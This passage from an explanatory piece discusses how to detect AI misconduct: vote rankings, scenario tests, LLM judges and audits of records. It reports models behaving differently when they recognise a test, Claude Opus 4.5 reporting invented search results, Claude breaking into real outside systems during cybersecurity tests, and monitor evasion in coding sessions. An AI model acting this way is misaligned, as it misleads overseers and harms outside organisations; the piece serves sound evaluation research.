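Votes would be a poor way to detect this problem even if voters could see the agents' actions. A voter who asks for help with fraud wants the fraud to succeed, and might well prefer the agent that helps. The separate safety evaluation that Chiang and colleagues suggest makes particular sense for such requests.

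### When a constructed situation misleads

A scenario test is meant to show what a model would do in real use, but its results can make the model look better or worse than it is. A model may behave well because it recognises the test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict with the user's preference as a test and sided with the user, so they trained beliefs into the models instead.

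A bad action in a test can also have a harmless explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing fake defamatory content about Anthropic and reported invented results instead. This looked like deception to protect the company. A closer look showed that the model had taken the content for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, and it had been trained to resist such attacks. The action was still undesirable, but it was weaker evidence of intent to deceive than it first appeared.

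The model that judges the runs can also introduce error. Arena found that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. This bias may not extend to verdicts on a model's own misconduct, but researchers should check those verdicts against those of people or other models.

Arena's sandbox had no real user to add context or press the agent further, and its ranking doesn't yet include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. The ranking is better suited to comparing its 15 open models under the same conditions than to estimating how often any of them would help a criminal.

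### Searching the records

An audit of records avoids some of the artificiality by looking for misconduct that has already happened, and it can find events too rare to affect a vote. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. Even if voters met such conduct equally often, the 27,189 votes behind Claude Fable 5's September rating would more likely than not include no example.

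That first search missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as serious.

Such a search finds only what its designers look for. A scan for internet access would miss an agent that quietly falsified a local file. Anthropic was also using its own model to audit its own models. Comparing companies is even harder, because outsiders rarely have access to the records. Even in the public coding sessions that contained monitor evasion, each model had worked on a different, non-random set of tasks, so a higher rate of evasion might reflect riskier tasks. Arena avoids that problem by assigning models at random.

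The four incidents also complicate the distinction between tests and real use. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected Claude to the open internet, so its actions affected real organisations.
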